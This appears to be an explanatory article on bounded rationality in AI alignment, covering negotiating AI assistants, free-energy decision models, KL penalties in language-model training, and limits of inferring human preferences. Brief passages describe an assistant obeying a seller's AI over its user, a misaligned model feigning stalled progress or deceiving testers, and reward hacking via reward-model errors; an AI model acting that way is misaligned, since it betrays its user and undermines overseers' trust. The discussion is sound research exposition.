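# Bounded rationality and interacting agents in AI alignment

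## The idea and where it comes from

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an analysis of the field's literature, defines AI alignment as research that tries to ensure that artificial intelligence benefits people. In much of this work, researchers consider one person with settled wishes and one AI system that should carry them out. A research group in Prague and others with similar views instead start from the assumption that people choose with limited knowledge, time and attention, that AI systems have limits of their own, and that both have to deal with other people and AI systems.

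Suppose a woman wants a used car and has an AI assistant that learns her taste from what she clicks. She searches late in the evening after work. She opens the first five listings, skips the long descriptions, and twice saves a car far over her budget because the photograph was good. If the assistant treats every click as a considered choice, it will conclude that price hardly matters to her and that she dislikes everything below the fifth listing. The next day she tells it to buy a car. The seller's AI assistant writes that this is an amazing deal she will regret missing. Developers train assistants to be helpful and follow instructions, so hers may simply agree to the deal.

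The bargaining half of this case is a real research set-up. Jan Kulveit, who founded the Prague group, told Daniel Filan (2024) in the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that the group uses car sales as a toy model, because nobody wants their negotiator to obey the other side's negotiator. He thought such bargaining was probably already happening unnoticed, for instance when someone's assistant contacts a customer support line that also runs on a language model.

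The programme rests on two claims. The first is that the people AI should serve are boundedly rational, meaning that their choices fall short of the ideal in patterned ways because their knowledge, time, memory and computation are limited. An assistant designed without accounting for these limits will mistake the effects of tiredness for preferences. The second claim is that AI systems are also boundedly rational and act among other agents. A designer who overlooks those other agents may test an assistant carefully with its own user but never learn how it behaves with other people's AI systems.

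### Agents, utilities and games

In this literature, an agent is anything that can usefully be described as choosing actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm or a program. The principal is the person or group whose interests an AI system should serve, here the woman who wants a car. A principal can also have conflicting preferences. Utility is a number that expresses how much an agent values an outcome; machine learning researchers usually call it "reward". Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

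A game is any situation in which each agent's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The table below shows one moment of the car sale as a game, with invented numbers. The first number in each cell is the buyer's utility and the second is the seller's.

| | Seller's assistant lists the car's faults | Seller's assistant leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's assistant buys at once | 4, 3 | −6, 2 |
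| Buyer's assistant pays for an inspection first | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |

The seller's assistant does best to list the faults in both rows, because if it leaves them out, an angry buyer comes back for a refund or an inspector finds them anyway. When it lists them, the buyer's assistant gets 4 by buying at once and only 3 by paying for an inspection. The top left cell is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own.

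All of that assumes the seller's assistant never makes mistakes. Suppose instead that it accidentally overlooks a fault one time in five. Buying at once now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2, while inspecting first has 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, so the buyer should inspect. The two options are equally good at an error rate of one in nine, and above that rate the equilibrium choice of buying at once is worse for the buyer. The best choice changes only because the seller's assistant is less reliable, since everyone's preferences and the quality of the buyer's assistant's reasoning are the same as before.

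In a discussion with Filan, Kulveit asked whether an equilibrium among boundedly rational agents would still hold if the agents got smarter. He gave the example of a board game position between two players of known strength, and asked whether its value changes if both players become stronger. He wanted more people to test this empirically.

### From satisficing to resource rationality

The idea of bounded rationality is much older than the alignment field. Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* opens by describing the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant about his surroundings, has stable and well-ordered preferences, and can calculate which course of action best satisfies them. Simon doubted that this was a sound basis for any theory. The paper does not use the phrase "bounded rationality". The phrase first appeared in his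 1957 collection *Models of Man*, according to the introduction to a reprint by Competition Policy International.

Simon proposed instead that people "satisfice". They set an aspiration level, the minimum result they consider good enough, and take the first option that meets it. One of his examples was a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as very satisfactory. He anticipated the objection that this rates $16,000 and $25,000 equally, although any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. The rule seems more reasonable when offers arrive one at a time and waiting is expensive. The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics, in its entry *Herbert Alexander Simon*, explains that people satisfice because information about alternatives is costly and nobody can know the consequences of many decisions. Simon, a political scientist by training, received the Nobel Prize in economics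 in 1978.

Computer scientists approached bounded rationality as a design problem. In most environments, a machine cannot maximise expected utility with every action. *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), describes the weaker standards that the AI researcher Stuart Russell distinguished. One is calculative rationality, which describes a program that would eventually find the best choice, though perhaps too late to act on it. Bounded optimality is more useful. An agent is boundedly optimal if its expected utility is at least as high as that of any other agent with the same computational resources. Russell and Devika Subramanian developed this idea in 1995. They optimised the whole program, including its thinking time, whereas older theories optimised each action separately.

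Meeting the standard is hard in practice. In their survey, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that Russell and Subramanian, with Ronald Parr, had already defined a weaker version that is easier to attain, and that Shlomo Zilberstein preferred to study programs that reason about how to use their own thinking time. They also write that Simon's bounded rationality has largely remained separate from AI research. That separation helps explain why a small group could still find basic work to do in the 2020s.

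Psychologists then applied the engineers' standard to people. Lieder (2020) redefines human rationality as the use of mental strategies that make the best of the brain's limited time and computational resources. He draws explicitly on Russell and Subramanian and calls the result resource rationality. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) try to reconcile the mind's most impressive skills with people's apparent irrationality. A habit that looks like a mistake in isolation may be reasonable for a brain that also needs its resources for other tasks.

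The three ideas are related but distinct. Satisficing describes how people stop searching, though they may not stop at the best moment. Engineers who aim for bounded optimality look for the best program that a given machine can run. Resource rationality is a method for explaining human thought that assumes the mind comes reasonably close to bounded optimality.

If the woman looking for a car satisfices, her silence about the sixth listing is no evidence of her taste, because she never looked at it. If skimming is a sensible way to use half an hour when she is tired, an assistant that knows how tired she is and how long she has can predict which errors she will make and allow for them. None of this works if her mistakes have no learnable pattern, and experiments are needed to find out how much of human error has one.

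### Alignment interfaces

Kulveit had been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In 2022 he and Tomáš Gavenčiak announced the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University in Prague. On its page *Natural and artificial intelligence*, the university's Center for Theoretical Study describes the subject as advanced AI systems and their interactions with each other and with humans. The Center lists methods that range from machine learning and information theory to ecology.

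The founders built their account around the "alignment interface", the boundary between any two systems with different goals. Such interfaces exist between a user and her assistant, between an AI company and the system it trains, and between that company and a government. Each has its own alignment problem. In their view, most researchers study one interface and set aside the rest of the world, assuming that the problems are independent or nearly so. Typically, they work on aligning the first very powerful AI with its creators and expect that AI to solve the remaining problems, including political ones.

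Kulveit and Gavenčiak thought it quite likely that the problems interact strongly. They gave the example of a narrow AI system that is aligned with its owner and good at modelling and persuading people. Even if the interface between owner and machine worked perfectly, the system would still change politics, and perhaps relations between states, and those changes would affect everyone's dealings with AI. They also expected proposals to make AI truthful to affect several interfaces in the same way.

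Their first list of projects covered agents composed of other agents, principals with conflicting wishes, and ecosystems of AI services in which no single system is strong enough to take over. Bounded rationality was not on the list by name, but it became central soon afterwards. Kulveit told Filan that by 2024 the group was splitting most of its time between a formal theory of how boundedly rational agents interact and experiments in which language models negotiate or combine their preferences.

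He also gave a reason for studying interactions, which he took from network science and statistical physics. When a system has many parts, the structure of their interactions can matter so much that one may leave out most details of the parts. His everyday example is a court of law, where someone who sues does not need to know what kind of coffee the judge likes. The analogy is attractive but limited, because courts, unlike a market full of AI assistants, have had centuries to become insensitive to which particular people are in them.

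### The objection from the hardest interface

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, made the sharpest criticism immediately, in a comment under the announcement. He argued that the interface between developers and one powerful AI is vastly harder and more lethal than all the others, and different in kind. He granted that an employee who sells a laboratory's code abroad is a horrible security problem, but said that solving it takes none of the skills needed to build a superhuman machine that does not kill everyone. He said much the same of persuading governments. He believed that nobody has a workable plan for the technical problem, so people turn to problems that look less hopeless and then draw diagrams that make the two kinds of problem look related.

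That comment contains two claims: that the technical problem is the hardest, and that it is separate from the others. One can accept the first and still expect the problems to interact. The programme is undermined only if they are separate, because then nothing learned about negotiating assistants or fallible users would apply to the machine that matters most.

Kulveit replied in the same discussion, and more fully in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). He thought the disagreement came from a deeper one about whether AI abilities arrive in jumps or along steep but continuous curves. If they jump, weak systems that can neither kill anyone nor help with alignment are followed by strong ones that can do both, and lessons from before the jump do not carry over. If the curve is continuous, there must be systems in between, such as a model that has begun to deceive but is bad at it. Developers could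 use test tasks to watch for early deception, slow or halt training, and try out ideas on a system that is not yet lethal. Politics and daily life would also change a great deal before the most powerful systems arrived, and no single AI would be stronger than the rest of the world combined.

He did not claim that continuity solves alignment. *Continuity Assumptions* includes a scenario in which people align individual human-level systems almost perfectly and still end up powerless, with no idea what is going on in the world. This scenario is the best argument for looking beyond the hardest interface, but it does not count against Yudkowsky's view that people will fail at that interface first.

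Several readers doubted that continuity was the main issue. One imagined a learning algorithm that goes from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence within a day. Its progress would be continuous, but nobody would have time to use the intermediate systems. The same reader expected that even two years would be wasted, because competition would rule out a pause. Kulveit answered that an algorithm that powerful would have had noticeable predecessors, and that developers with sensible oversight can stop a training run. Another reader pointed out that a misaligned system might pretend to have stopped improving. The exchange ended without agreement. Kulveit's reply leaves room for his programme, since the other interfaces have time to matter in a gradual transition, but it also leaves open whether results from those interfaces will help with the hardest one.

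### What each kind of evidence can show

The car sale illustrates what different methods can contribute. The break-even rate of one slip in nine is a theoretical result. It follows from the numbers in the table and holds for any two agents with those utilities, but we can't use algebra to work out how often a real assistant leaves out a fault.

For that, researchers have to run the sale many times with language models as both buyer and seller, and vary the model, the instructions or the price. Kulveit stressed to Filan that such work needs only the kind of model access any outside programmer can get, and that it gives theorists somewhere to try out their ideas. The results apply to the models and set-up tested, and a newer model may behave differently. With a person as buyer or seller, researchers can also see how people respond to a machine's mistakes, though usually in a short session with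 small sums at stake.

Outside the laboratory, users spend real money and are as tired as they would normally be, but nobody assigns them assistants at random. If one assistant's customers pay more for their cars, the assistant may negotiate poorly, or it may have attracted buyers who were in a hurry.

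## A mathematical model of one agent with limited reasoning

To allow for a tired shopper's errors, the designer of her assistant needs a rule that connects what she values with what she picks. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) derived one from assumptions about the resources needed to decide. They give the example of an antelope choosing which way to flee. A predator would probably eat it before it had compared every route. Their agent weighs the utility of its choices against the resources needed to work them out. It picks better options more often, but does not always pick the best.

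### The price of a decision

Ortega and Braun start with the effort needed to narrow down possibilities. They assume that this effort depends only on probability, that reaching a less likely event takes more effort, and that narrowing in stages takes the same total effort as narrowing all at once. Suppose twelve cars are equally likely choices. Cutting the list to four and then to one involves probabilities of 1/3 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/12, while the effort for the two steps must add up. Only a logarithm turns multiplication into addition in this way, so the effort to reach an event of probability p must be −(1/β) log p, where 1/β is the effort per unit of information. This rate differs between systems. A train facing north or south stores one bit, as a coin does, but turning the train around takes much more work.

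The agent has a default policy, the probabilities with which it would act out of habit if it did no thinking. Deciding means moving from these probabilities to better ones. The agent pays for the move according to its KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the default. It chooses the policy p that maximises

F(p) = Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log [p(x) / p₀(x)]

Here x runs over the options, U(x) is the utility of an option, p₀(x) is its default probability and p(x) is its probability after thinking. The first sum is expected utility. The second is the KL divergence, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The factor 1/β is the amount of utility subtracted for each nat. Researchers call F the free energy, a term from thermodynamics. According to *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), the model borrows only the form of the optimisation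 problem from thermodynamics and implies no literal temperature.

Finding the maximum takes no calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. First write down a candidate answer:

p\*(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x) exp(βU(x))

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(x) = (1/β) log [p\*(x) / p₀(x)] + (1/β) log Z. Substituting this for U(x) in the objective cancels the default probabilities and leaves

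F(p) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p ‖ p\*)

Only the last term depends on p. It is zero when p equals p\* and lowers the total for any other p, so p\* is the single best policy. The agent therefore chooses each option with probability proportional to its default probability times exp(β × utility). Machine learning researchers call this the softmax rule.

At β = 0 the penalty per nat is infinite, so the agent follows its default. As β → ∞ the penalty falls to zero, and the agent always takes the best option.

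### Choosing among three cars

Suppose the woman from the car example has three cars left on her list, worth 10, 8 and 0 to her. Without thinking, she would pick each with probability 1/3. With β = 0.5, the weights are exp(5) ≈ 148.4, exp(4) ≈ 54.6 and exp(0) = 1. Dividing each by their sum, 204.0, gives probabilities of 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.5%.

| β | First car (10) | Second car (8) | Third car (0) | Expected utility | Information cost (nats) |
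|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 45.7% | 37.4% | 16.8% | 7.57 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 9.42 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 1.8% | about 0% | 9.96 | 1.01 |
| → ∞ | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10.00 | 1.10 |

At β = 0.5, each nat of information lowers the free energy by two units of utility. Her 0.49 nats therefore lower it by about 0.98, to 8.44. If she always picked the best car, she would get a utility of 10, but subtracting 2.20 for the information would leave 7.80, so she does better by allowing some mistakes.

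She is exp(0.5 × 2) ≈ 2.7 times as likely to choose the first car as the second, whatever else is on the list. If every utility doubled and β halved, her behaviour would not change. So an observer who sees only her choices cannot tell strong preferences from careful thinking, which makes it hard to infer her utilities.

Ortega and Lee (2014) argue in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that an agent too limited to find the best car tries to maximise ordinary expected utility and runs out of resources. The agent doesn't optimise a trade-off, though to an outside observer it looks as if it had. They contrast this with Russell's approach, in which a program reasons about the resources its own thinking uses.

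Ortega and Lee also point out that an agent can follow the rule without evaluating every option. For example, the woman can open a listing at random and take the car with probability exp(β(U − 10)), which is 1 for the first car, 0.37 for the second and 0.007 for the third. If she doesn't take it, she again opens a listing at random, possibly the same one. Her choice then has exactly the probabilities in the table, and she opens 2.2 listings on average, though she has to know that no car is worth more than 10. This makes her one of Simon's satisficers, with an aspiration level that she redraws at random for each listing.

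### The same car listed twice

Now suppose the dealer posts the second car on two websites. The cars are the same as before, but a uniform default gives each of the four listings a probability of 1/4. The weights add up to 258.6, so the first car's share drops from 72.7% to 57.4%, and the second car's two listings together get 42.2%. With ten copies of the second car, the first car's share would fall to 21%. A dealer could apparently win customers just by posting the same car repeatedly.

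We can fix this by splitting the second car's default probability between its two copies, so that each copy gets 1/6 and the other two cars keep 1/3 each. The probability of choosing the first car then returns to 72.7%, and the probability of choosing each copy is 13.4%. The uniform default caused the problem, so the exponential part of the rule doesn't need to change.

The repair works only if the modeller knows that the two listings are the same car. The theory doesn't specify how to divide the default between near copies, such as the same model in another colour. A shopper who clicks at random and doesn't notice the repetition would actually buy the second car more often, so the uniform default may describe her better.

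Some models penalize low entropy, meaning choices that are less spread out, and have no explicit default. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, note that this amounts to assuming a uniform default. They also see problems with entropy and KL penalties when actions are ordered. If $9,100 and $20,000 are equally unusual offers for someone who normally bids $9,000, a KL penalty treats them as equally large departures from habit. They use Wasserstein distance instead, which depends on how far probability has to move along the scale.

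### The same formula in language-model training

Developers often train language models on human feedback in two stages. They first fit a reward model to predict which of two replies a person will prefer. They then adjust the language model to earn high predicted reward, with a penalty for KL divergence from its original version. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the optimum of this second stage is the rule above, where the original model is the default, predicted reward is the utility and the penalty per nat is 1/β. (In that paper, β is the penalty per nat, the reciprocal of Ortega and Braun's β.) Control theorists had published the exponential form by 2007, and Dymetman writes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

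The penalty prevents what Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse, in which the best policy puts all its probability on whichever reply has the highest reward. In practice, collapse makes text less fluent and less varied. By the identity, the best policy with the penalty is the original model with its probabilities reweighted, so replies that were very rare may stay rare. Suppose the original model gives a reply with reward 10 a probability of one in a thousand, and a reply with reward 8 a probability of one in two. At β = 0.5, the odds of the better reply against the other improve only from 1 to 500 to about 1 to 184.

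The duplicate problem doesn't arise here because the original model already divides its probability among the different wordings of a reply. If all the wordings earn the same reward, their total probability doesn't depend on how many there are.

Korbak and colleagues prefer to read the formula as Bayesian inference, the updating of beliefs on evidence, with the original model as the prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. This lets them distinguish training failures where the developers set the wrong target from those where the model fails to reach the target. They admit that their account gives little guidance on practical settings. It also does not explain the experimental finding that reward during training grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

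The identity describes the optimum, which actual training may not reach. PPO, a common training algorithm, only approximates it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. DPO, a rival method, builds the formula directly into its training objective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates the gap by comparing training with a weaker penalty to repeatedly replacing the default with the latest version of the model. In theory, k rounds with replacement have the same optimum as one run with 1/k of the penalty weight. The two set-ups reached similar scores from the reward model, but replacing the default gave significantly higher true reward, which the shared formula can't account for.

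Even the exact optimum is only as good as the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied reward models that contain errors. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. Such a policy moves a little probability onto the rare replies that the reward model overrates most. The penalty for this grows with the logarithm of the replies' rarity, but heavy-tailed errors grow faster than that logarithm. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warned that future sources of reward might not be, since heavy tails are common in real applications.

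*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty gave a higher predicted reward at a given distance from the original model, but no higher true reward than stopping training early.

The identity also does not imply that a trained language model makes decisions the way a hurried person does. The woman must spend effort on information each time she shops, whereas developers penalize the model for departing from its earlier behavior only during training.

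### Hedging against an adversary

Ortega and Lee found another reading of the same objective. They rewrote the KL term as the result of a game in which the agent picks its probabilities and an imaginary adversary then subtracts a cost C(x) from the utility of each option. The adversary can't subtract whatever it likes, because it has to pay a penalty that grows exponentially with the cost. Maximising free energy turns out to be equivalent to solving

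max over p, min over C: Σ p(x) [U(x) − C(x)] + Σ p₀(x) exp(βC(x))

The adversary's best reply is C(x) = (1/β) log [p(x) / (βp₀(x))]. The adversary subtracts most from the options whose probability the agent has raised most relative to the default. In the three-car example, it subtracts 2.95 from the first car and 0.95 from the second, and adds 7.05 to the third, which the woman almost never picks. All three cars are then worth 7.05 to her. Ortega and Lee prove that this equality always holds at the solution, and they point out that players who mix strategies at a Nash equilibrium make each other indifferent in the same way.

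If she always picked the first car, the adversary would take 3.58 from it and leave her with 6.42. She gets 7.05 by spreading her choices across the cars, so the randomness that looked like error can also be described as protection against the adversary. We can't tell from her choices which description is right, because both lead to the same probabilities. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) extends the analysis to a wider family of penalties.

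For a language model, the adversary's costs C correspond to the amounts by which the reward model overrates replies. The agent is protected against only some of these errors. The adversary's penalty is an average of exp(βC) over the default policy, which is infinite for heavy-tailed errors. The adversary therefore never chooses such errors, and the agent does not guard against them. A faulty reward model may still contain them, and Kwa and colleagues found that the KL penalty fails in this case.

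### Attention, foresight and curiosity

The model is closely related to rational inattention, the economic theory that people choose how much to learn before they act. *Choice at Finite Capacity* treats the agent as a communication channel and distinguishes a limit on information from a penalty for using it. For any single decision, the two can produce the same choices. For example, a limit of 0.49 nats gives the woman the same choices as a penalty of two units of utility per nat. Their effects differ when the stakes change. If all three utilities double and the penalty stays fixed, she uses more information and picks the first car 88% of the time. If the limit stays fixed instead, she can't use more information and still picks it 72.7% of the time.

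Rational inattention also explains the default. For someone who faces many similar decisions, the default that requires the least information processing is her own average behaviour across them. A duplicate listing therefore shares the original's probability without any change to the model.

Both models leave out people who think clearly but not far enough ahead. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) models an agent that follows a tree of possible decisions to a certain depth and uses a subjective estimate for everything beyond it, as recent chess programs do. Such an agent can make quite different errors. Under the softmax rule at β = 0.5, the woman buys the worthless car once in 200 times. But if the car is worthless because it needs a repair next year, and she only considers the first month, she may rate it best and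 buy it every time. A modeller can still use the softmax rule for her, but only after replacing the true utilities with her mistaken estimates, which the rule doesn't supply.

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes an agent's predictions and preferences as probability distributions. The agent acts to bring the futures it expects closer to those it prefers. For a single choice with known outcomes, this is equivalent to the model above, because the last line of the derivation shows that maximising free energy is the same as minimising the divergence from p\*. The theories differ when the agent cannot observe something relevant, such as whether a car's engine is sound. According to *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), an active inference agent will look for such information without the exploration bonus that programmers otherwise add to the reward.

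*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) formally compares the models and finds that a suitably extended version of the bounded-rationality model contains the same drive to explore, plus a tendency to keep options open. Such behaviour can reduce accuracy. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) finds that minimising divergence leads to probability matching, which people often show in experiments. For example, someone who knows that a lamp lights up on the left 70% of the time guesses left 70% of the time. They are right 58% of the time, compared with 70% if they always guessed left. In a changing environment, the benefits of the extra exploration can outweigh this loss.

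In *Path Divergence Objective*, a 2024 paper from Kulveit's group, Gavenčiak, Hyland and colleagues propose a model of an agent in an environment that is partly random and only partly visible. They derive it from the fact that agents are physically embodied and need resources to process information. One parameter sets how rational the agent is, from highly irrational to perfectly rational. They say that the model captures curiosity, novelty-seeking and the gap between what people intend and what they do, and they suggest using it to simulate interactions between agents of differing rationality. *Free-Energy Equilibria*, also from the group, extends a similar approach to games.

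### Whether the model can fit anything

Critics of free-energy models suspect that they can accommodate any behaviour. In *The lure of free energy*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made this charge against the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, on which active inference draws. In its simplest form, the principle explains action as an attempt to make one's predictions come true. Schwarz objected that someone who reaches for a slice of pizza knows that they aren't eating it yet. The theory needs a separate source of goals. Friston seemed to Schwarz to find it in the states typical of a species, but typical states differ from desirable ones. Most insects die very young without trying to, and many animals seek to mate, although mating takes up very little of their lives. Schwarz concluded that the principle is far too unspecific to support a unified theory of the mind.

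Defenders reply that the general principle is meant to be close to a tautology, and that testable content comes from the particular model a researcher builds with it. The overview on LessWrong's *free energy principle* page contains nearly the opposite complaint to Schwarz's, that the principle rests on very specific assumptions which may restrict where it applies. Both complaints can be right, since a theorem may need special conditions and still not determine an animal's preferences. *Free-Energy Equilibria* represents preferences with a probability model separate from the agent's beliefs. This answers the pizza objection, but someone still has to specify the preferences.

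Most of Schwarz's argument doesn't apply to Ortega and Braun's model, because the model takes utilities as given. The general charge that such a model can be made to fit any behaviour does apply. Ortega and Lee concede that for any policy one can construct an objective which that policy optimises. If the utilities, the default and β can all be chosen freely, no single set of choice frequencies can refute the model. Suppose a shopper picks the three cars 10%, 20% and 70% of the time. The model fits perfectly if β = 1, the default is uniform and each car's utility is the logarithm of its observed frequency. It fits equally well if β = 0 and the default equals the observed frequencies.

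The model becomes testable when researchers hold those parts fixed across situations. Suppose they record how often people choose each car from all three and from each pair. This gives five independent frequencies, two from the full list and one from each pair. The model has only two adjustable numbers, the weights of the first and second cars relative to the third, which leaves three predictions that could turn out false. One is that the first car will still be 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the second when the third is taken off the list.

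The duplicate listing is another such test. A researcher who commits to a uniform default predicts that the first car's share will fall to 57%, and is wrong if it stays at 73%. The researcher could then split the default between the two listings to make the model fit, but the split counts as a prediction only if it is made beforehand, because the listings are visibly the same car.

The same standard applies to the Path Divergence Objective. A model that covers behavior from highly irrational to perfectly rational can match almost any overall level of performance. Evidence for it would therefore have to come from the pattern of people's mistakes, and from whether a parameter fitted on one task also fits another.

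## Working out what a fallible person wants

The choice rule in the previous section predicts choices from utilities. An assistant learning its user's taste has to work in the opposite direction. Researchers call this reward inference, which means working out what someone values from what they do or say they prefer. When the evidence is a series of actions, such as a driver's route, they usually call it inverse reinforcement learning.

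Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses for rewards inferred from behavior. A developer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver can accept a reward that differs from the driver's real motives, provided the robot drives well. An assistant that acts for its user in situations she has never faced needs her actual preferences. Inferring those is much harder because it depends on a model of how her preferences lead to her actions, including her mistakes.

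### One statistic, five readings

Suppose a person chooses A over B 75% of the time when both cost the same. The softmax rule with a uniform default sets the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln 3 ≈ 1.10, equal to β times the utility gap. The gap is therefore 1.10 if β = 1 and 2.20 if β = 0.5. But perhaps she looks at the options only half the time and otherwise guesses at random. Her guesses then account for 25 of the 75 percentage points. The other 50 come from the times she looks, so she must pick A every time she does.

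| Assumption about her | What the 75% implies |
|---|---|
| Noisy choice, β = 1 | A is better by 1.10 |
| Noisy choice, β = 0.5 | A is better by 2.20 |
| Looks half the time, otherwise guesses | A is better, by an unknown amount |
| Picks A three times in four from habit, β = 0 | Nothing about A or B |
| Tends to pick what she likes less, β = −1 | B is better by 1.10 |

A wrong positive β does no harm if the same β governs all her choices, because it scales every gap by the same factor and doesn't change the order of her preferences. The error matters when the assistant must compare the gap with something it learned another way. Suppose A now costs more, and the assistant knows the extra cost is worth 1.5 units of utility to her. It should buy B if β is 1 and A if β is 0.5.

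The last two rows look silly, and most people would dismiss them at once. The 75% gives no grounds for doing so.

### The impossibility argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state this difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores actions, paired with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to recover both parts from it. They make this task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer can already predict what the person will do in every situation, so more observation would add nothing.

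Take the woman from the car example, who opens only the first five listings. At least three pairs fit everything she does:

- A rational planner with reward R, where R is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else. She opens five listings because that is exactly what she values.
- An anti-rational planner with reward −R. She always takes the action with the lowest reward, and opening five listings is what she would most like to avoid.
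- A fixed habit with no reward. She opens five listings and doesn't value anything.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged for any pair, so even a sensible account of a person's wants and weaknesses has a mirror image that fits equally well. Explaining her behaviour as habit makes the observer's problem worse. A planner that ignores the reward function produces the same behaviour with any reward function, so her behaviour rules out no set of wants.

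An assistant that misjudges what a person wants can cause her large regret, which is the value she loses because the assistant didn't follow the policy that is best for her. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function that her behaviour can't rule out and under which the regret is at least half the largest possible.

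The main result of the paper is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the data, doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Anyone who has the pair can get the behaviour with one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three odd pairs can be produced from the behaviour by short instructions, such as "give 1 for whatever she does", so they are about as simple as any pair can be. The account we would call reasonable has to separate her wants from her mistakes, which they argue takes a good deal of extra information. Its mirror image needs only two more minus signs, so an observer who prefers simplicity can't even tell whether she likes cars or hates them.

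The paper acknowledges a weakness in its argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the correct pair is written as the single character 0. The paper replies that such a language is unreasonable, though defining a reasonable language is an old open problem. The objection doesn't help the observer much, since someone would have to know the right answer to design the language.

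People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about wants or planners that do not follow from observation. For example, one might assume that a choice someone regrets within the hour was a mistake, or that what she says when rested counts for more than what she clicks at midnight. Resource rationality, the idea that the mind makes good use of its limited resources, could also supply such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also require human goals to roughly match what evolution selects for, which they are certain is false.

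So the theorem shows that every working method of reward inference relies on an assumption of this kind, not that reward inference is hopeless. The source of that assumption is worth checking for each method.

### What a wrong assumption costs

Most researchers have taken their model of human behaviour from a short list, of which Skalse and Abate name three standard examples. One assumes that people always act optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, applies the softmax rule to the long-run value of each action. The third, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. All three are plainly too simple, so Skalse and Abate asked how far a person's behaviour may depart from a model before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

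They first had to define "wrong", because some differences between reward functions don't matter. They prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by three operations: multiplying by a positive number, moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average, and potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. A model is robust to a given kind of mistake if an observer who uses it, given unlimited data, still infers a reward function that ranks policies in the same order as the true one. They also use a looser standard, which requires only that the two reward functions have the same optimal policies.

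Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) write in *Supervised Reward Inference* that an incorrect model of a person's behaviour almost always produces an incorrect reward function. Boltzmann rationality, for example, finds the right optimal policies only if people take the best action more often than any other, because the softmax rule gives the most frequent action the highest value. Suppose a website always puts a woman's second-best car at the top of the page, and she therefore picks it 60% of the time and the best car 40%. At β = 0.5, an observer would rate the second-best car 0.8 units higher than the best, when it is really 2 units lower. Watching her for another year would only make the observer more certain of the wrong ranking.

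This makes the softmax rule safer for careful choices than for browsing. The type of action also matters. Schwarzer and colleagues report a result by Hong and colleagues that, for continuous actions such as steering, arbitrarily small errors in the model of behaviour can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. This is a worst case, and typical errors may be smaller, but making the model slightly better doesn't rule it out.

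### Mistakes can be informative

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a robot could infer the reward better from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one, provided it modelled each correctly. They had expected the opposite. The result held in all three of their test environments for some types and amounts of irrationality, using simulated people.

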